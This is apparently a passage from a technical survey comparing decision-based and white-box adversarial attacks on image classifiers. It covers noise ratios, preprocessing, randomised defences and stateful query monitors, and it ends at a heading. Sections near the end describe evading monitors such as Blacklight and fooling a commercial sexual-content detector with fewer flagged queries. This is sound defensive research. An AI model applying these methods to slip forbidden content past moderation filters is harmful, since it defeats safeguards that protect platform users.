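The ratio of decision-based to white-box noise depends as much on the white-box attack as on the decision-based one. Carlini and Wagner measured a mean ℓ2 distance of 0.85 on CIFAR-10 with their own version of DeepFool. Brendel and colleagues used the Foolbox version on a network with the same architecture, and their score converts to a median of 0.13. On Inception-v3, the corresponding figures are 0.91 and 0.12.

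The difference on CIFAR-10 probably has little to do with one paper reporting a mean and the other a median, because the Carlini–Wagner attack's figures there are much closer, with a mean of 0.17 in the 2016 paper and a median of 0.15 in the 2017 paper. A difference between the DeepFool implementations is the more likely cause. The Boundary Attack would seem to need less than a sixth as much noise as a white-box attack if it were compared with the 2016 version of DeepFool.

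The amount of noise also depends on the attack's objective function. Carlini and Wagner compared several, and the worst led to about three times as much noise as the best. The worst was cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which earlier papers had recommended most often. So a threefold difference between two papers could come entirely from how well their white-box attacks work.

The figures for untargeted attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 are fairly consistent, and 0.11 to 0.18 is a reasonable reference range. Brendel and colleagues' scores convert to medians of 0.11 for DeepFool and 0.18 for Carlini–Wagner. The 2019 attack that follows the boundary with true gradients reached 0.13, and Carlini–Wagner reached 0.14 in the same paper.

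### HopSkipJump's own comparison

Chen and colleagues briefly compare HopSkipJump with white-box attacks on undefended networks. They give an average ℓ2 distance of 0.33 for targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 and report that targeted HopSkipJump reaches a comparable distance with 5,000 to 10,000 queries. Their median distances for HopSkipJump support this: 0.41 after 5,000 queries and 0.21 after 20,000 on the ResNet, and 0.34 and 0.19 on DenseNet, a deeper network.

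At 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's reported noise is about a third lower than Carlini–Wagner's, but the two attacks were run on different networks. Chen and colleagues apparently took the Carlini–Wagner figure of 0.33 from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 results, which give exactly that average for their own nine-layer network. HopSkipJump was run on networks of 20 and 121 layers. Carlini and Wagner warn that results on different models are not directly comparable.

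The comparison is also between a mean and medians. This matters little here, because Brendel and colleagues' targeted score for Carlini–Wagner on the nine-layer architecture converts to a median of 0.30. However, the compared results still come from different networks.

On ImageNet, targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks added noise averaging 0.96, while HopSkipJump's targeted median after 20,000 queries was 10.95, about 11 times as much. Per pixel value, the ratio is 15, because Carlini and Wagner attacked larger images (299×299 pixels) than Chen and colleagues did (224×224). The ratio is 12 when HopSkipJump is compared with Brendel and colleagues' median of 0.93 on VGG-19, which also takes 224×224 images. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the targeted attack can't match white-box attacks on ImageNet within 25,000 queries.

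### An untargeted attack compared with a targeted one

The same paragraph reports that untargeted HopSkipJump performs comparably on ImageNet with 10,000 to 15,000 queries. This comparison still uses the white-box figure of 0.96 from the targeted attack, and targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones.

On Inception-v3, the noise added by Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged 0.32 when any wrong label would do, 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. Comparing an untargeted attack with a randomly targeted one therefore introduces a factor of three from the difference in goals alone.

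The untargeted average of 0.32 is a fairer reference. HopSkipJump's untargeted median after 20,000 queries was 0.84, or 2.6 times as large. After adjusting for the different image sizes, it was 3.5 times as large per pixel value.

A comparison on ResNet-50 is better still, since both sides use the same kind of network, the same image size and medians. Compared with Brendel and colleagues' white-box medians of 0.11 and 0.18, HopSkipJump's median was 4.6 to 7.9 times as large after 20,000 queries, 13 to 22 times as large after 5,000 (when it was 2.30), and 54 to 92 times as large after 1,000.

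These ratios still combine results from two papers with different setups. Chen and colleagues used 100 images from ten classes, while Brendel and colleagues used 250 images. The networks may also differ, because Chen and colleagues cite a later version of the ResNet design. Even the two white-box attacks, which ran on the same network in the same paper, differ by a factor of 1.7. An estimate of roughly five to eight times is about as precise as these data allow.

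Noise eight times as large as a white-box attack's can still be barely visible. After 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median noise for untargeted attacks is below 3.0, the standard ℓ2 limit for ImageNet. The gap matters more to an attacker with only 1,000 queries, whose noise is still more than three times that limit.

### Why the gap grows with image size

The flat-boundary calculation explains why CIFAR-10 and ImageNet give such different answers. Suppose an attacker at the boundary spends all Q queries on a single estimate of the direction perpendicular to it. The cosine between the estimate and the true direction is about 1/√(1 + πd/(2Q)), where d is the number of pixel values. If the attacker then searches from the original image along the estimated direction, they reach the boundary after the shortest distance r divided by that cosine. This gives

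noise ÷ minimum noise ≈ √(1 + πd/(2Q))

HopSkipJump divides its queries among many smaller batches, which on a flat boundary leads to nearly the same distance.

| Image | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries | Queries to get within 10% of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28×28 greyscale | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 5,900 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 colour | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 23,000 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 colour | 15 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.1 million |

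The formula predicts that decision-based attacks nearly match white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 after about 20,000 queries, and HopSkipJump's measured distances match the white-box ones at about that point. On ImageNet, the formula predicts that this takes about a million queries. The Boundary Attack did need about that many, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, because the attack uses each label much less efficiently than the formula assumes.

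The measured untargeted ratios on ImageNet exceed the predicted ones by a factor of roughly four to six at 1,000 queries and at most about two at 20,000. The targeted ratio is still more than three times the predicted one at 20,000 queries. Curved boundaries probably explain much of the gap between measured and predicted ratios.

The shortest distance r cancels out of the formula. If a model's boundary is twice as far away, both kinds of attack need twice as much noise, and the ratio stays the same. On a flat boundary, the ratio depends only on the number of queries per pixel value.

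### When the largest pixel change is the measure

Chen and colleagues also compare HopSkipJump with the basic iterative method, a white-box attack, using ℓ∞ distance. The white-box averages they give, 0.014 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet, again match Carlini and Wagner's results for targeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's median distance for targeted attacks was twice the white-box average after 5,000 queries. After 20,000 queries it was 0.010, which is below that average.

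On ImageNet, the median noise for targeted decision-based attacks was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries, nine times the figure for the basic iterative method. Carlini and Wagner's own ℓ∞ attack added less noise than that method, with an average of 0.006, so the decision-based figure is about 15 times as large.

The untargeted ImageNet figures are much closer, at 0.007 for HopSkipJump and 0.004 for white-box attacks, but this ratio of less than two probably understates the gap. Carlini and Wagner round their adversarial images to whole grey levels, so the smallest possible change is one grey level, or 0.004. All three of their ℓ∞ attacks, including the simple FGSM, average 0.004, which suggests that they have reached this minimum. HopSkipJump has no such minimum because it works with fractions of a grey level.

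The newer ℓ∞ attacks ADBA and DPAttack succeed on every tested ImageNet image within 5,000 queries, but under a limit of 0.05. That limit is more than 12 times the average change that white-box attacks needed on Inception-v3, so an attack can reach 100% success under it and still add much more noise than a white-box attack.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, the paper that introduces DPAttack, also compares the two kinds of attack in theory. It claims that attacks like RayS, which search over plus and minus signs, can match FGSM if they have enough queries. Its theorem bounds how well the signs they find agree with those of the true gradient:

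(share of correct signs) − (share of wrong signs) ≥ (average slope / largest slope) × (1 − error)

Here the slopes are the absolute values of the gradient, and the error measures how often the search picks the wrong group of pixels to flip. If the average slope is a tenth of the largest, the theorem guarantees only 55% correct signs, even with an error of zero. It guarantees that every sign is correct only if all the slopes are equally large.

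FGSM is also easy to match. In the easiest targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it needed an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.015, compared with 0.009 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The search over signs could do better than FGSM because it measures where the boundary is, while FGSM relies on the slope at the original image.

### Typical images and difficult ones

Nearly all the HopSkipJump figures above are medians, which describe a typical image. HopSkipJump does worse on averages. In Xu and colleagues' 2025 experiments, its mean ℓ2 distance on Inception-v4 was 11.65 after 10,000 untargeted queries. That is 36 times the 0.32 mean that Carlini and Wagner reached on Inception-v3 in 2016, with images of the same size.

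Newer attacks narrow this gap considerably. By the same comparison, QEBA's mean of 3.66 is 11 times the white-box mean. PARS-OPT, which also uses surrogate models, has a mean of 3.05, just under ten times the white-box mean. In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, ARS-OPT-S has a mean of 7.38, about eight times the white-box mean of 0.96, while HopSkipJump's mean is about 20 times as high as the white-box mean.

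Because the two Inception networks are different, these ratios are even rougher than the ones for ResNet-50. But there is good reason to expect a larger gap in means than in medians. Zheng and colleagues found that, for some ImageNet images, every decision-based attack they tried either failed or needed a great many queries, with a limit of 10,000 per untargeted attack. Visualisations suggested that these images lie unusually far from the decision boundary.

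A decision-based attack that runs out of queries on such an image can leave a very large perturbation, and a few of these can dominate the mean. White-box attacks seem less prone to this. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image, and its mean perturbation for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 was only about 10% above the median reported by Brendel and colleagues. The medians therefore understate the uncertainty for someone attacking one particular photograph.

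### Models trained to resist attacks

Some defences appear to reverse the ranking of white-box and decision-based attacks. When Brendel and colleagues attacked networks protected by defensive distillation, FGSM failed completely, while the Boundary Attack still worked. It needed 8% more noise than on the undefended network for MNIST and 52% more for CIFAR-10. They describe the perturbations as fairly similar in size, which understates the increase on CIFAR-10.

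On a distilled MNIST network, Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJump performed about as well as Carlini–Wagner once it had 10,000 to 50,000 queries. FGSM fails on this network because distillation makes the gradients it uses vanish. Carlini–Wagner avoids the problem by using the logits.

Adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples, is a harder test because, unlike distillation, it has held up well against strong attacks. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4% for the basic iterative method.

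This win is over only one gradient-based attack, which may be weak against such a network. On a similar network, the 2019 attack that follows the boundary with true gradients needed only about a third as much noise as Carlini–Wagner. HopSkipJump left the MNIST network with 87.58% accuracy, which Chen and colleagues describe as close to the best white-box results. So with 50,000 queries on small greyscale images, decision-based and white-box attacks performed about equally well.

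With fewer queries, the extra noise lowers a decision-based attack's success rate more on adversarially trained networks than on undefended ones. If the attack needs k times the minimum noise, then under a limit of ε it succeeds only on images within ε/k of the decision boundary. On an undefended network, nearly every image may be that close, so the attack loses few successes even at k = 5. Adversarial training moves the boundary to a distance near ε for many images, where a white-box attack can still reach it but the decision-based attack can't.

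The success rates in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* fit this explanation. With 1,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 89.5% of images against the undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 but 44.5% against an adversarially trained network. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, RayS reached 20.5% and the best version of DPAttack 22.5%. These rates can't be converted into a noise ratio without the white-box success rate on the same images, and the paper's baselines are other decision-based attacks.

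Zheng and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training sharply reduced the success rates of targeted attacks, but that the attacks used about as many queries as on an undefended ResNet-50.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

Most of the ratios so far come from convolutional networks designed before 2018. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, are now common and seem harder to fool with decision-based attacks. Zheng and colleagues divided the average number of queries by the success rate for five ImageNet networks. For most attacks, this figure was higher on the transformer ViT-B/16 and on ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, than on ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

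White-box attacks, by contrast, worked at least as well on the modern networks as on the ResNets. In their tests of transfer attacks, Zheng and colleagues also tried perturbations on the network that had produced them, which amounts to a white-box attack, and none of the 12 networks withstood it. With a limited number of queries, the difference in success between white-box and decision-based attacks is therefore probably larger on modern networks.

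It is less clear whether the noise ratio is also larger. Zheng and colleagues attribute the resistance of modern networks to smoother boundaries that lie further from the images. More distant boundaries would also force white-box attacks to add more noise, but a test with a fixed noise limit won't show this if the limit is high enough for nearly every white-box attack to succeed.

CLIP seems even harder to attack. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* attacked a large version of it on photographs from ObjectNet, a dataset of household objects in unusual positions, with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The table compares the share of attacks that succeeded with the share for ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs.

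| Model and queries | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| CLIP, 1,000 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| CLIP, 3,000 | 73.0% | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| CLIP, 15,000 | 91.5% | 95.5% | 98.0% |

On CLIP, the attacks needed up to about 15 times as many queries to reach the success rates they had on ResNet-50. Image size can explain only part of this. This version of CLIP takes 336×336-pixel images, which have 2.25 times as many values as ResNet-50's, so the flat-boundary formula predicts 2.25 times as many queries. The rest is not necessarily due to the model, because the photographs also came from different datasets.

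None of the large benchmarks compares the noise of the two kinds of attack. Measuring the difference directly would require running a well-tuned gradient-based attack and a decision-based one on the same images and the same transformer, and reporting the distance for each image.

### Noise ratios by query budget

The HopSkipJump columns show its median ℓ2 distances (Chen et al., 2019) divided by white-box medians converted from scores in Brendel et al. (2017). The last column compares the Boundary Attack with the best white-box attack on the same network, using only the 2017 scores. For ImageNet, the untargeted white-box figures come from ResNet-50 and the targeted one from VGG-19, while HopSkipJump's figures come from a ResNet-50 in both cases. Ratios below 1 in the HopSkipJump columns most likely reflect differences between the networks.

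| Dataset and goal | White-box median (2017) | HopSkipJump, 1,000 queries (2019) | HopSkipJump, 5,000 queries (2019) | HopSkipJump, 20,000 queries (2019) | Boundary Attack, run to convergence (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 1.31 (Carlini–Wagner) | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| MNIST, targeted | 1.94 (Carlini–Wagner) | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.13 (DeepFool) | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
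| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.30 (Carlini–Wagner) | 8.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.11 (DeepFool) to 0.18 (Carlini–Wagner) | 54–92 | 13–22 | 4.6–7.9 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 0.93 (Carlini–Wagner) | 78 | 42 | 12 | 1.3 |

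## Preprocessing, random noise and query monitoring around a single model

The attacks described so far sent their images directly to a neural network, at the network's own resolution and with fractional pixel values. A deployed classifier usually sits behind other software, which may shrink or compress each upload, add random noise to it, or compare it with earlier uploads. A decision-based attacker then learns less from each query or can send fewer queries. These obstacles matter much less to a white-box attacker, who can include most preprocessing in the gradient calculation and doesn't need to query the live system.

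### Pixels that the model never sees

A preprocessor is a fixed operation, such as resizing, that is applied before the model. If a service accepts photographs of 1024×1024 pixels and its network takes 224×224, the simplest method, nearest-neighbour resizing, keeps about one pixel in 21 and discards the rest. Two uploads that differ only in the discarded pixels become the same image and get the same label, so the second query reveals nothing new. Most of each random perturbation that HopSkipJump tests falls on discarded pixels. Any noise the attack leaves there adds to the ℓ2 distance without helping to change the label.

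Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured this effect on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They attacked 1,000 images with 5,000 queries each and tried several settings for every attack. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distances for untargeted HopSkipJump at its best setting, measured on the image the attacker uploads.

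| Preprocessor | Attack ignores it | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing, 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bicubic resizing, 1024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear resizing, 1024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits per value | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

With nearest-neighbour resizing, the ℓ2 distance increases by a factor of 16.5/3.6, or about 4.6, which is also the ratio of the image widths, 1024/224. The average change per pixel value therefore stays at 2.4 grey levels. The distance rises because the attack adds noise to 21 times as many pixel values.

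The noise the attack needs does not grow with the size of the image. Sitawarin and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that labels a single pixel black or white, with a threshold of 0.5. A fully white pixel has to change by 0.5 to be labeled black. If the input grows to 2×2 pixels and the resizing step keeps only the top-left one, changing that pixel by 0.5 is still enough.

The flat-boundary formula predicts almost the same increase. The shortest distance r stays the same, while the number of pixel values d rises from 150,528 to 3,145,728. With 5,000 queries, √(1 + πd/(2Q)) rises from 6.9 to 31, a factor of 4.5. A white-box attacker would need no extra noise, since they can see which pixels affect the output. On an undefended ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median noise after 5,000 queries was 13 to 22 times the white-box figure. If resizing increased that noise by the same factor of 4.5,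 an attacker who ignored the resizing would add roughly 60 to 100 times as much noise as a white-box attacker.

An attacker who knows the resizing method can avoid nearly all of this increase. Sitawarin and colleagues run HopSkipJump on the small image, then calculate the smallest change to the large photograph that makes it shrink to the result. For nearest-neighbour resizing, this changes only the pixels that the resizing keeps. The same method removes the smaller increase from cropping. A 256×256 image has 31% more pixels than its 224×224 centre, which should raise the ℓ2 distance by about 14%. Without the method, most of the attacks in the study added 12% to 16% more noise.

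More queries did not make up for ignoring the preprocessor. Sitawarin and colleagues tested targeted QEBA, the variant of HopSkipJump that searches fewer dimensions, with budgets from 500 to 50,000 queries per image. Accounting for nearest-neighbour resizing reduced the noise by a factor of about 4.5 to 4.8 across that range.

They conclude that knowing the preprocessor matters more than having the best attack. This is clearly true for large photographs resized with nearest-neighbour. Sign-OPT reaches 5.8 when it accounts for the resizing, far below the 16.5 that HopSkipJump reaches without doing so. With cropping, however, HopSkipJump does better without this knowledge (4.2) than Sign-OPT does with it (5.8).

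### Why bilinear resizing costs more

Bilinear resizing calculates each new pixel as a weighted average of a two-by-two block of old ones. If the new pixel falls exactly in the middle of the block, each old pixel has a weight of 1/4. The smallest ℓ2 change that raises the new value by 0.1 then adds 0.1 to all four old values, a distance of √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. If the new pixel falls exactly on an old one, the other three have no weight and the distance is only 0.1.

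The average effect lies between these extremes. Let f be the new pixel's horizontal position between two columns, from 0 to 1, so that the horizontal weights are 1 − f and f. The sum of their squares, f² + (1 − f)², averages 2/3 over all positions. The vertical weights work the same way, so the squares of the four combined weights add up to 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 on average. The square root of 4/9 is 2/3, so the gradient for the large photograph is about two thirds as long as it would be with nearest-neighbour resizing. If the boundary is flat, the shortest distance to it is then 1.5 times as large.

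This predicts a distance of 3.6 × 1.5 = 5.4 for an attacker who accounts for the resizing and 16.5 × 1.5 ≈ 25 for one who doesn't. The measured distances are 6.0 and 25.5. Bicubic resizing uses 16 old pixels but puts more weight on the nearest ones, so it weakens the noise less. The same calculation gives a factor of about 1.2 for bicubic resizing, and the measured factor is 1.25.

The averaging increases the shortest distance itself, so a white-box attacker also has to add about 1.5 times as much noise. The ratio of decision-based to white-box noise should therefore be about the same with bilinear resizing as with nearest-neighbour resizing.

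Running the attack on the small image can leave more noise than ignoring the preprocessor when the original is only slightly larger. With bilinear resizing from 256 to 224 pixels, this method left noise of 6.1, compared with 5.1 for the attack that ignored the preprocessor. The method minimises the distance between the small images, which differs slightly from the distance between the originals. Noise fell to 3.4 with Sitawarin and colleagues' other method, which works on the original image and uses a model of the preprocessor to favour changes that survive preprocessing.

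### Rounding and compression

Every service that accepts ordinary image files has at least one preprocessing step, rounding, because these files store only whole grey levels. HopSkipJump's test steps are normally a tiny fraction of a grey level, so rounding makes its test images almost identical and removes nearly all the information.

The attack's settings strongly affect how much noise it adds. With 8-bit rounding, HopSkipJump's mean distance was 29.1 at the default setting and 5.0 at the best one. Accounting for the rounding reduced it to 3.9, close to the 3.6 without a preprocessor. *Preprocessors Matter!* reports in its introduction a sevenfold increase in noise, to 28.5, for nearest-neighbour resizing at the default setting. Tuning reduces that increase to 4.6-fold, but bilinear resizing causes a sevenfold increase even with tuning.

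Coarser rounding can help an attacker who knows about it. Four bits allow only 16 values, 17 grey levels apart, so a tiny change to a pixel just below a rounding threshold can raise its rounded value by 17 levels. The preprocessor can therefore amplify well-aimed noise. This may be why the informed attack needs less noise with 4-bit rounding (3.1) or JPEG compression (1.5) than with no preprocessor (3.6). The loss of image quality may also move some photographs closer to the decision boundary. A white-box attacker would benefit from either effect too.

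For JPEG, the advantage of the informed attack depends on the number of queries. In the targeted QEBA test, it reduced the noise by a factor of only 1.1 after 500 queries, but by 2.5 after 10,000 or more. Tuning was just as important. The informed untargeted HopSkipJump attack produced noise of 22.2 at its default setting, 15 times as much as at its best setting.

### Several preprocessors in a row

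Real systems often resize, crop and compress an image in sequence. Sitawarin and colleagues tested three such chains with targeted QEBA. Against the network without preprocessing, the attack reaches a mean distance of 19.1.

| Chain | Attack ignores it | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| Resize 1024 to 256, crop to 224, round to 8 bits | 122.4 | 97.9 |
| Resize 1024 to 256, crop to 224, JPEG quality 60 | 283.1 | 153.7 |
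| Resize 512 to 224, round to 6 bits | 89.8 | 49.0 |

An attacker who knows the whole chain adds 20% to 46% less noise, but still 2.6 to 8 times as much as on the network alone. The abstract's claim that informed attacks work as well as attacks on the bare model holds for cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing, but not for these chains, which are the most realistic cases in the study. Part of the remaining noise may be avoidable, since a white-box attacker could choose changes that survive every step.

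An attacker first has to find out which preprocessors the system uses. Sitawarin and colleagues guess a preprocessor, then change an image in ways that preprocessor would erase. If the label changes anyway, they rule out the guess. On public models hosted by Hugging Face, identifying a resizing step took 632 queries on average when the output could be any size from 200 to 800 pixels, and about 49 when they considered only common settings. Identifying an arbitrary crop took 52 queries, and identifying a JPEG quality level took 70.

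Identifying the preprocessor takes far fewer queries than the 5,000 used to attack each image, and the attacker needs to do it only once per system. The method works only if the true preprocessor is among the candidates, so an unusual or secret operation would be harder to identify.

### Image-scaling attacks

Resizing also allows an attack that doesn't depend on any weakness in the classifier. In an image-scaling attack, which Quiring and colleagues studied in 2020, the attacker builds a large image that shows one thing at full size and another after the system shrinks it. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would give a label that doesn't match the full-size image, because it receives only the shrunken version.

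Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1024 to 224 pixels makes this possible because it reads fewer than 5% of the pixels. An attacker could replace just those pixels with a complete second photograph. If the two photographs are 100 apart in ℓ2 distance at the small size, they differ by an average of 66 grey levels per pixel value. The large image also changes by an ℓ2 distance of 100, which averages only 14 grey levels per pixel value but is 27 times the distance of the informed HopSkipJump attack.

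In 2022, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz attacked the resizing step and the classifier together. Sitawarin and colleagues used this attack, called SNS, as a baseline and adapted it to other preprocessors. With nearest-neighbour resizing, SNS nearly matched their own attack in the untargeted setting, at 3.9 compared with 3.7. In targeted attacks it was much worse, at 112.6 compared with about 33.

### Random noise in the system

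A defender can also make the system's answers unpredictable by adding random noise to each input or randomly changing some of the labels. Sitawarin and colleagues cite two papers, from 2021 and 2022, in which small amounts of random noise hindered all the decision-based attacks of the time.

HopSkipJump's binary search is particularly vulnerable to wrong answers because it never returns to a part of the line it has ruled out. On a 28×28 image, the search takes about 15 queries. If each of the model's answers has a 5% chance of being wrong, 54% of searches contain at least one wrong answer. An early mistake can leave the attack far from the boundary, where all its test images get the same label.

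Wrong labels do less damage to the direction estimate, which averages many answers. If a share ν of the answers is wrong, the useful signal is multiplied by 1 − 2ν. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula, the attacker can compensate by multiplying the batch size by 1/(1 − 2ν)². Provided the attack has found the boundary, it then needs 23% more queries when 5% of the answers are wrong, and 56% more when 10% are wrong.

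Adding noise to the input causes a different problem because it blurs the boundary. Over a certain distance, the probability of each label changes gradually, from nearly always "cat" to nearly always "dog". HopSkipJump's tiny test steps hardly change these probabilities, so the answers it gets are nearly random. Longer steps help, and without noise they work about as well as short ones.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' PopSkipJump uses this by taking test steps about 1,700 times as long as HopSkipJump's on CIFAR-10. It also replaces the binary search with a statistical one, which estimates where the boundary is, how blurred it is and how often the labels are wrong. The attack updates these estimates after each answer and chooses the most informative next query. It then uses the estimates to calculate how large a batch it needs to estimate the direction as well as HopSkipJump does without noise.

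The table shows the median noise on MNIST, relative to PopSkipJump's, when a given share of labels is random. The last column is for a version of HopSkipJump that sends each query three times and takes the majority answer.

| Labels changed at random | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, each query sent three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 6.0 | 2.2 |

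When 10% of the labels are random, HopSkipJump's noise becomes six times as large, while PopSkipJump's stays the same. Sending each query three times reduces HopSkipJump's noise, but with 10% random labels it still adds more than twice as much noise as PopSkipJump and uses 2.3 times as many queries.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested three published randomised defences: random cropping and resizing, Gaussian noise on the input, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. They found that these defences gave almost no extra protection, because PopSkipJump eventually reached about the same distance as HopSkipJump did on the undefended network. In a small test on 100 MNIST and 50 CIFAR-10 images, with labels sampled at random from the network's own probabilities, PopSkipJump's distances were also similar to those of white-box attacks.

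However, at high noise levels PopSkipJump could need a million queries per image, so randomisation may still protect a system that limits queries. All the experiments used small images, and attacking larger ones takes more queries.

The distances also understate how much noise a practical attacker needs, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues moved each result to the point where the original and wrong labels are equally likely. An image there fools the system only about half the time, and fooling it more reliably takes some extra noise. Random labels have a drawback for the defender, since a system that changes 5% of its answers also misleads its ordinary users.

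### Monitors that look for similar queries

Decision-based attacks send many nearly identical images. A single HopSkipJump batch contains at least 100 images that a person couldn't tell apart. A monitor can record queries and raise an alarm when too many are alike, a defense called stateful detection.

The first such monitor compared queries from the same account, so an attacker with several accounts could avoid it. Blacklight, from 2022, compares each query with earlier ones from all users. It rounds the pixel values, calculates short fingerprints of pieces of the image, and flags the query if enough of them match those of an earlier query. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) points out that monitors of this kind can mistake harmless images for an attack. A surveillance camera, for example, may send thousands of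 nearly identical frames.

Several papers report attacks that evade these monitors. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) claimed the first effective one, for face recognition, in *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition*. OARS (2023) adapts existing decision-based attacks to evade Blacklight, using the monitor's rejections as feedback. Lee and colleagues also evaded Blacklight, with a modified Boundary Attack that probed the monitor far less often than OARS and still found adversarial examples with little noise.

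In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) train attacks and defences against each other with reinforcement learning. Their attacks evade Blacklight even when it doesn't reveal that it has rejected a query. They conclude that a model needs active defences, which reject or mislead suspicious users, but that a fixed active defence is not enough against an attacker who adapts. Their own adaptive monitor fully withstood OARS.

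Lee and colleagues propose a monitor with two stages. The first finds groups of similar queries, using secret random choices that make it harder for an attacker to predict which images will count as similar. The second examines how the model's probabilities change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query based on the model's earlier answers, so the probabilities should follow a pattern over time. Lee and colleagues expect no such pattern for harmless images, although successive camera frames may well show one when the scene changes slowly.

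In tests on mixed sequences of harmless and malicious queries, the monitor detected up to 100% of attacks, including HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%. The reported figures for earlier monitors are 97% and 42%. The new monitor also detected OARS, but OARS is older than this design, and an attack built to evade the second stage would be a harder test.

Even a 6% false-alarm rate could be a problem. If one query sequence in 1,000 came from an attacker, the monitor would raise about 60 false alarms for every real attack. An operator could hardly suspend all the flagged accounts, but could slow down their queries or check the accounts more closely.

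Query monitoring does not move the model's decision boundary, so it does not change how much noise a white-box attack needs. Its effect on a decision-based attack depends on how early it stops the attack. Stopping an untargeted HopSkipJump attack on ImageNet after 1,000 queries instead of 20,000 leaves about 12 times as much noise in the adversarial image.

### When some queries cost more than others

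The papers discussed so far mostly count every query equally. That makes sense for a paid service with a fixed price per image, but not for a filter that blocks forbidden content. An upload that the filter lets through has little consequence, while one that it catches may lead to a suspended account. Debenedetti and colleagues call the second kind a flagged query and define the cost of an attack as

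cost = (all queries) × (basic cost) + (flagged queries) × (extra cost of a flag)

Decision-based attacks send many flagged queries because they work close to the decision boundary. HopSkipJump needed 1,752 queries to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10 on ImageNet, and 953 of them (54%) would have been flagged if the original label were forbidden. For the Boundary Attack, the share was 84%.

In an example from *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025), a social network suspends an account after 10 violations. If half of the attack's queries are flagged, the attacker loses the account after about 20 uploads. HopSkipJump needs 26 queries for its first binary search alone on a 224×224 photograph.

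Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks that send fewer flagged queries but more harmless ones. Their version of RayS reduced flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 and needed 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries overall. Their version of HopSkipJump was much less efficient, reducing flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 while sending 350 to 1,400 times as many harmless ones. It is worthwhile only if a flagged query is about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as a harmless one.

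Debenedetti and colleagues also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual content, using 200 images. The original attack reached a median ℓ∞ distance of 32 grey levels after 172 flagged queries, and the new version after 79. The resulting noise was noticeable but didn't hide what the images showed. On the models they ran themselves, the new version needed 103 to 181 flagged queries to reach 8 grey levels. They suspect that the commercial detector was harder to fool because it accepts only whole grey levels. RayS compares small differences in distance, and rounding hides any difference of less than one grey level.

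Salmani and colleagues adapted HopSkipJump and CGBA, which searches along a semicircle, to work with any ratio between the two costs. The table gives median ℓ2 distances for 500 photographs on one of their ImageNet networks. A harmless query has a cost of 1, and the third column assumes that half of an ordinary attack's queries are flagged.

| Cost of a flagged query | Total budget | Queries an ordinary attack can afford | HopSkipJump | Adapted HopSkipJump | CGBA | Adapted CGBA |
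|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | about 6,700 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 2.77 | 2.39 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 150,000 | about 3,000 | 4.66 | 2.16 | 2.22 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | about 500 | 23.72 | 12.28 | 9.97 | 6.23 |

Adapting the attack makes little difference when a flagged query counts as much as two to five harmless ones. When it counts as much as 100, adapting the attack cuts HopSkipJump's noise by more than half. At 1,000, the adapted attacks still do better than the ordinary ones, but even adapted CGBA adds more than twice the noise that the standard ℓ2 limit of 3.0 for ImageNet allows.

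## When the system contains several models

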